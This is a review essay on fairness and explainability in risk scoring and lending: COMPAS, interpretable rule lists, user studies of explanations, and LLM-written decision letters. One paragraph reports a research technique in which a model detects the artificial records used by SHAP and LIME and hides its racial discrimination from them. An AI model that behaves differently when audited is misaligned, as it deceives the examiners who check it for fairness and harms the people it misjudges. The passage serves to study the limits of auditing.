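Something like this may have happened to ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the software was biased against black people. Part of the evidence was a regression that predicted the scores from race, age, criminal history and other facts, and gave race a large weight.

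Rudin and colleagues argued that it was wrong to model the effect of age as linear in the regression. They looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible scores for their age. If the effect of age were linear, as the documentation implied, these scores would fall at a constant rate. Instead, the raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

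They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. For boosted trees, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is a good reason to distrust ProPublica's regression, but it doesn't clear COMPAS. Adding race reduced the error slightly in all eight comparisons that Rudin and colleagues reported. They also lacked the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and substance abuse, some of which could act as proxies for race. They acknowledge that only the company could verify their reconstruction.

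ProPublica's other main finding compares scores with what people later did, so it doesn't depend on an imitation. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk, according to *Algorithmic fairness*. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated white defendants low-risk almost twice as often as black ones. Northpointe disputed that this was bias.

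Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule using only age has the same problem. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white ones. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for COMPAS was larger, but they think differences in age and other features might explain the rest.

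That helps explain the unequal error rates, but it doesn't make them acceptable. Rudin and colleagues go further and call the comparison of error rates invalid because it ignores age and criminal history. This seems too strong, since someone wrongly labeled dangerous can object whether the label came from race, age or a record of arrests. The age rule does at least let everyone see the basis for the label.

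Querying the model wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites an experiment on COMPAS data in which Slack and colleagues hid a model's discrimination from SHAP and LIME. Both methods feed the model artificial records, so the researchers built a model that used race for real defendants but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial. An examiner who tested the model only on real records would have a better chance of catching the discrimination.

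### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks courts and lenders should stop trying to explain such models and instead use interpretable ones, whose rules are simple enough for people to read and check. One of her arguments is that an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. If explanations match the model 90 percent of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

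This argument works against ProPublica's regression and LIME, which both fit a second model to imitate the original. It is weaker against counterfactuals and integrated gradients, which don't imitate the original. A counterfactual such as "with one arrest, your risk would have been 50 percent" can be exactly true. The problem with both methods is that they leave out so much, which Rudin raises as a separate objection.

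Two of Rudin's other arguments apply to any secret or complicated score. The first is that judges often have information that the model lacks, and they need to know what it has already counted. COMPAS, for example, doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. The second is that long questionnaires lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, a form with 130 answers has about a 73 percent chance of containing an error, compared with about 3 percent for a form with three.

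The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. To test this, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to produce a list of rules that predicts arrest within two years. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
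3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. It was right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS.

The algorithm, called CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point to be worth adding. There are far too many lists to try one by one, but the software can discard most of them in large groups. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 percent of people, for a total of 0.36. Another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 35 percent of everyone. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first matching rule decides, so every list that begins this way totals at least 0.37 and can be discarded.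 When the search ends, the software has proved that no list built from the rules it was allowed to use has a lower total.

Other researchers have also matched COMPAS with very little information. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), who recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

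These results show that COMPAS's secret formula and 137 questions add very little accuracy on these data. The simple models may still not be good enough to use in court, since each makes the wrong prediction for one defendant in three.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

More recent evidence from Catalonia supports Rudin. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases from prison between 2010 and 2019 to train and test two models: a point system with small whole-number weights, and a boosted-tree model of a type that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. They tested both on people released in 2019 and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for those who reoffended and those who didn't. The point system scored 70.0 percent and the boosted-tree model scored 70.7 percent.

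Singh and Castillo also coded every feature in the point system so that a higher value meant more risk, and allowed no negative weights. An inmate who makes progress in prison, for example by improving their education, can therefore never get a higher score as a result. Singh and Castillo imposed a similar constraint on the trees, but with the point system anyone can confirm it by looking at the weights.

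On credit data, however, a readable model ranked borrowers less accurately than a neural network. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression, the readable model, had an AUC of 0.734, and the neural network had 0.792. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so the regression put about 27 percent of such pairs in the wrong order and the network about 21 percent.

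A difference of that size could matter to a lender and to the borrowers it misjudges. However, Rudin, who had worked on financial risk as well as criminal justice, wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Some readable models can also do better than ordinary logistic regression, which can't represent an interaction without extra terms. The toy lender's formula, R = 4uh + 2d, contains an interaction and is still easy to read. Alcarva's comparison may therefore overstate how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model, though it doesn't show by how much.

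Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. This would rule out COMPAS on the Broward County evidence, but it might allow Alcarva's network. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This weaker rule seems better suited to credit, where the performance lost by using an interpretable model probably varies between lenders. A regulator could then ask whether a gain like that from 0.734 to 0.792 justifies using a model that needs a separate explanation.

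### Readable models can also be unfair or wrong

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a point system for predicting who would violate parole. It scored people as higher risk for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Because these criteria were visible, people could see what was wrong with the system without an explanation method.

The rule list for Broward County has visible faults too. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. If she were 21 with the same record, it would predict arrest. Loomis's lawyers couldn't find out how COMPAS used sex, but a lawyer could read this list and challenge it.

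Unfairness can be harder to see when no single rule causes it. Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive characteristics, yet its disparate-impact ratio was 0.67, so a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at 67 percent of the rate for other applicants. The neural network's ratio was worse, at 0.58. Giving some training cases more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, another correction, achieved a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the uncorrected regression's. Reading the weights wouldn't have revealed these ratios, because they depend on who applies as well as on the model.

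A simple model can also predict poorly. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, which is fairly easy to read for anyone who has the weights. Among people released in 2019, it missed 84 percent of those who went back to prison. Its overall accuracy was 71.5 percent, compared with about 71 percent for predicting that nobody would return.

Readability doesn't get rid of predictive multiplicity either. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, but often quite different weights. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a random inmate 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of inmates. For the rest, the prediction depended on which model the prison service happened to choose, even though each model could have come with a complete and accurate explanation.

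Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the models produces. They compare this to an automatic appeal, because an inmate rarely has the information to show that an equally good model would have been more favourable. In their test, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 percent, compared with a typical single point system, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent.

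Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a bias in the training data. For the most recent years, the data included people who had returned to prison but left out those who had not, because it was too early to know whether they would. Reoffenders made up about 55 percent of the training cases but 29 percent of the test cases, so the models tended to overestimate risk.

Among the 1,881 people in the test, the lowest-score policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 77 more who went on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo defend this tradeoff on the grounds that overestimating risk harms the inmate. However, underestimating the risk posed by those 77 people would harm their victims.

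## What explanations do to the people who read them

Advocates of readable models assume that people will use a model better if they can see how it works. Researchers have tested that assumption, and similar ones about attributions and counterfactuals, on several thousand people. Some experiments measure whether people can predict what the model will do, some whether they make better decisions with it, and some whether they trust it more. It matters which of these a study measured, because an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions.

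### Readable models and their mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments the rounded predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

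In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

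The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Both remedies would be easy to try with loan officers or judges, though the participants here were laypeople pricing apartments.

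This does little to weaken Rudin's argument. The researchers read the model's weights to find an apartment it would get wrong, which is the kind of checking Rudin has in mind. Readable weights seem to help someone auditing a model more than someone working through one case after another.

### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a spurious signal, such as a tag added to the picture. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew that there might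 be a spurious signal.

Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. The third method lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
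|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without the warning. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to get people to reject a faulty model, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating by a point, so they may have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

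The researchers assessed integrated gradients by computer and did not show them to any participants. For a network that estimated bone age from X-rays and relied on a hospital tag, they compared the attributions with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.67, compared with well under 0.1 for two random images. For a network that ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46, so an examiner who saw the tag highlighted couldn't be confident that the network used it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious features after all, but its evidence also comes from computed scores, not human readers.

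### Counterfactuals compared with attributions

An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for a feature, instead of the single value an ordinary counterfactual gives. The toy lender could tell the declined applicant at (1, 1, 1) that any utilisation from 0 to 0.25 would lead to approval, so the applicant would also know that lowering it below 0.25 would still get them approved.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation. First, 236 participants estimated house prices while seeing an AI's prediction. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than the control group's. Next, participants guessed what the AI would predict for new houses, and no group did better than any other. Finally, they chose whether to make an estimate themselves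 or let the AI make it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group, but only when participants could see all ten features of the house.

Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they report the "superiority" of intervals for understanding and trust. The differences between the explanation types weren't statistically significant, and the first task measured the quality of people's estimates more than their understanding of the model. On the direct test of understanding, in which people guessed the AI's predictions, explanations made no detectable difference.

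Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a task closer to lending. Each of 288 people, most with little experience of loan decisions, accepted or rejected eight applications. They worked without AI, with AI alone, or with AI and one of four kinds of explanation: similar examples, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. Neither feature contributions nor counterfactuals improved accuracy enough to meet the significance threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on whether people followed it. The odds that they did were about 3.4 times as great when its confidence was high.

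A follow-up analysis was more favourable to counterfactuals. On the usual reading of its coefficients, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, and by only 0.03 when it was right. So they may have helped people notice bad advice, which is what a bank would want from a human reviewer. The result needs replicating, because Cau and Spano hadn't planned this analysis as a test. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature contributions, so asking people which explanation they find clearest may be a poor way to choose one.

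These participants were playing the lender. Applicants have to act on the advice, and they differ in which changes they find hard. For *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days and studied which counterfactuals they preferred. A model of how participants chose predicted the preferred option with 84 percent accuracy. The researchers take this as support for measuring how hard a change is for each person, instead of using one distance measure for everybody. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), based on ratings by about 200 people, found that feasibility and trust best predicted satisfaction. But someone can be satisfied with feasible advice that won't work once the lender retrains its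 model.

### Trusting more without deciding better

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That trust may be misplaced, since participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) often equated decisions they could understand with fair ones. In an experiment with 929 people on how AI allocates resources, a team including the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer found that a favourable result was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness and trust.

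More trust in an AI helps only if people still reject its bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants could explore the advice through a dashboard or a chat interface, with explanations that included SHAP values and counterfactuals. The chat interface slightly improved understanding and trust, but people relied on the AI too much with both interfaces, and even more when a language model ran the conversation. The paper suggests that the cause may be an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have an explanation of it. A bank that adds such a tool to improve human review could therefore make its reviewers more likely to accept bad advice.

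### Explained rulings and fewer appeals

The same problem is more serious in court, where the reader has to decide whether to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

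On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for people who read how it had reached its recommendation. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier paper by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reported a consistent result: making an AI judge's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges.

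Fewer appeals can be good or bad, depending on which ones disappear. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. If explanations cut the share who appeal from 60 to 50 percent regardless of the merits, the courts avoid 90 pointless appeals, but 10 more wrong rulings go unchallenged. That spares 90 people expense and false hope, while the other 10 might lose their liberty over an error that an appeal would have corrected.

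A faithful explanation could do better than this by discouraging the 900 and giving the 100 something to object to. Glenn Rodríguez needed to know whether the mistake on his COMPAS form had changed his score. An unfaithful explanation could have led him to believe it hadn't, even if it had. Since much of the effect on trust came from feeling respected, an unfaithful explanation might build almost as much trust as a faithful one, at least until someone checked it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* asks whether explanations for litigants have to be faithful or only plausible. They have to be faithful if their purpose is to help people contest rulings.

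The reported averages don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones. A more useful experiment would include both kinds of ruling, with both faithful and misleading explanations, and measure whether the people who appeal are those who received mistaken rulings. Studying real litigants would also help, because they have more at stake than people imagining a case. That evidence may be slow to arrive. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found the justice system measures AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

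### Letters written by language models

Few applicants could understand a chart of SHAP values. Even the expert participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, found such plots confusing, and two thought they might mislead. One solution is to have a language model turn the attributions into a letter. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a controlled study of how such texts affect people's trust and their sense of understanding. However, if the text is wrong, people can believe they understand a decision when they don't.

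In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) examined the texts themselves, using 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets covering credit, employment and education. For each decision, they gave a language model the person's data, averages for accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and the model wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. One letter to a loan applicant gave the 48-month repayment period as the main problem, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants.

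The five language models differed greatly in how often they correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4 percent and GPT-4o mini only 71.2 percent. Most errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the German Credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, presumably because having no account sounds like a weakness. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account and lower their chances.

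Such errors can affect one group more than another even when the language model does not use group membership. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor regardless of the SHAP values. It was the most important factor for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women, so the letters identified the main factor correctly for 90 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women. An American lender that sent those letters would give many women the wrong principal reason.

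To test whether the group label also mattered, Van den Bulck and colleagues disclosed it, withheld it, or swapped it while leaving everything else unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote letters about law school applications, it added a statement that race and gender had played no part to 38 percent of those for non-white applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell from 38 to 10 percent. The disclaimers were true, but they took up part of the word limit. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 28 percent when the researchers withheld their race. Labels also affected tone, as GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about girls' school results when the prompt labelled the girls as boys.

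Withholding race, sex and age from the language model mostly removes the differences in content and tone, but not the false statements, which come from the rest of the person's data. Using a more accurate model removes the differences in accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two most accurate, was also the model that wrote the disclaimers. A lender therefore needs both remedies and can also check each letter against the SHAP values before sending it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the claims from each letter for comparison, and that model made no errors on 94 of the 100 letters they checked by hand.

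That check would catch a letter that misreports the attributions, but it wouldn't detect whether the attributions themselves misrepresent the model. If another feature had ranked first under different reference cases, the language model could have written an equally fluent letter about it.
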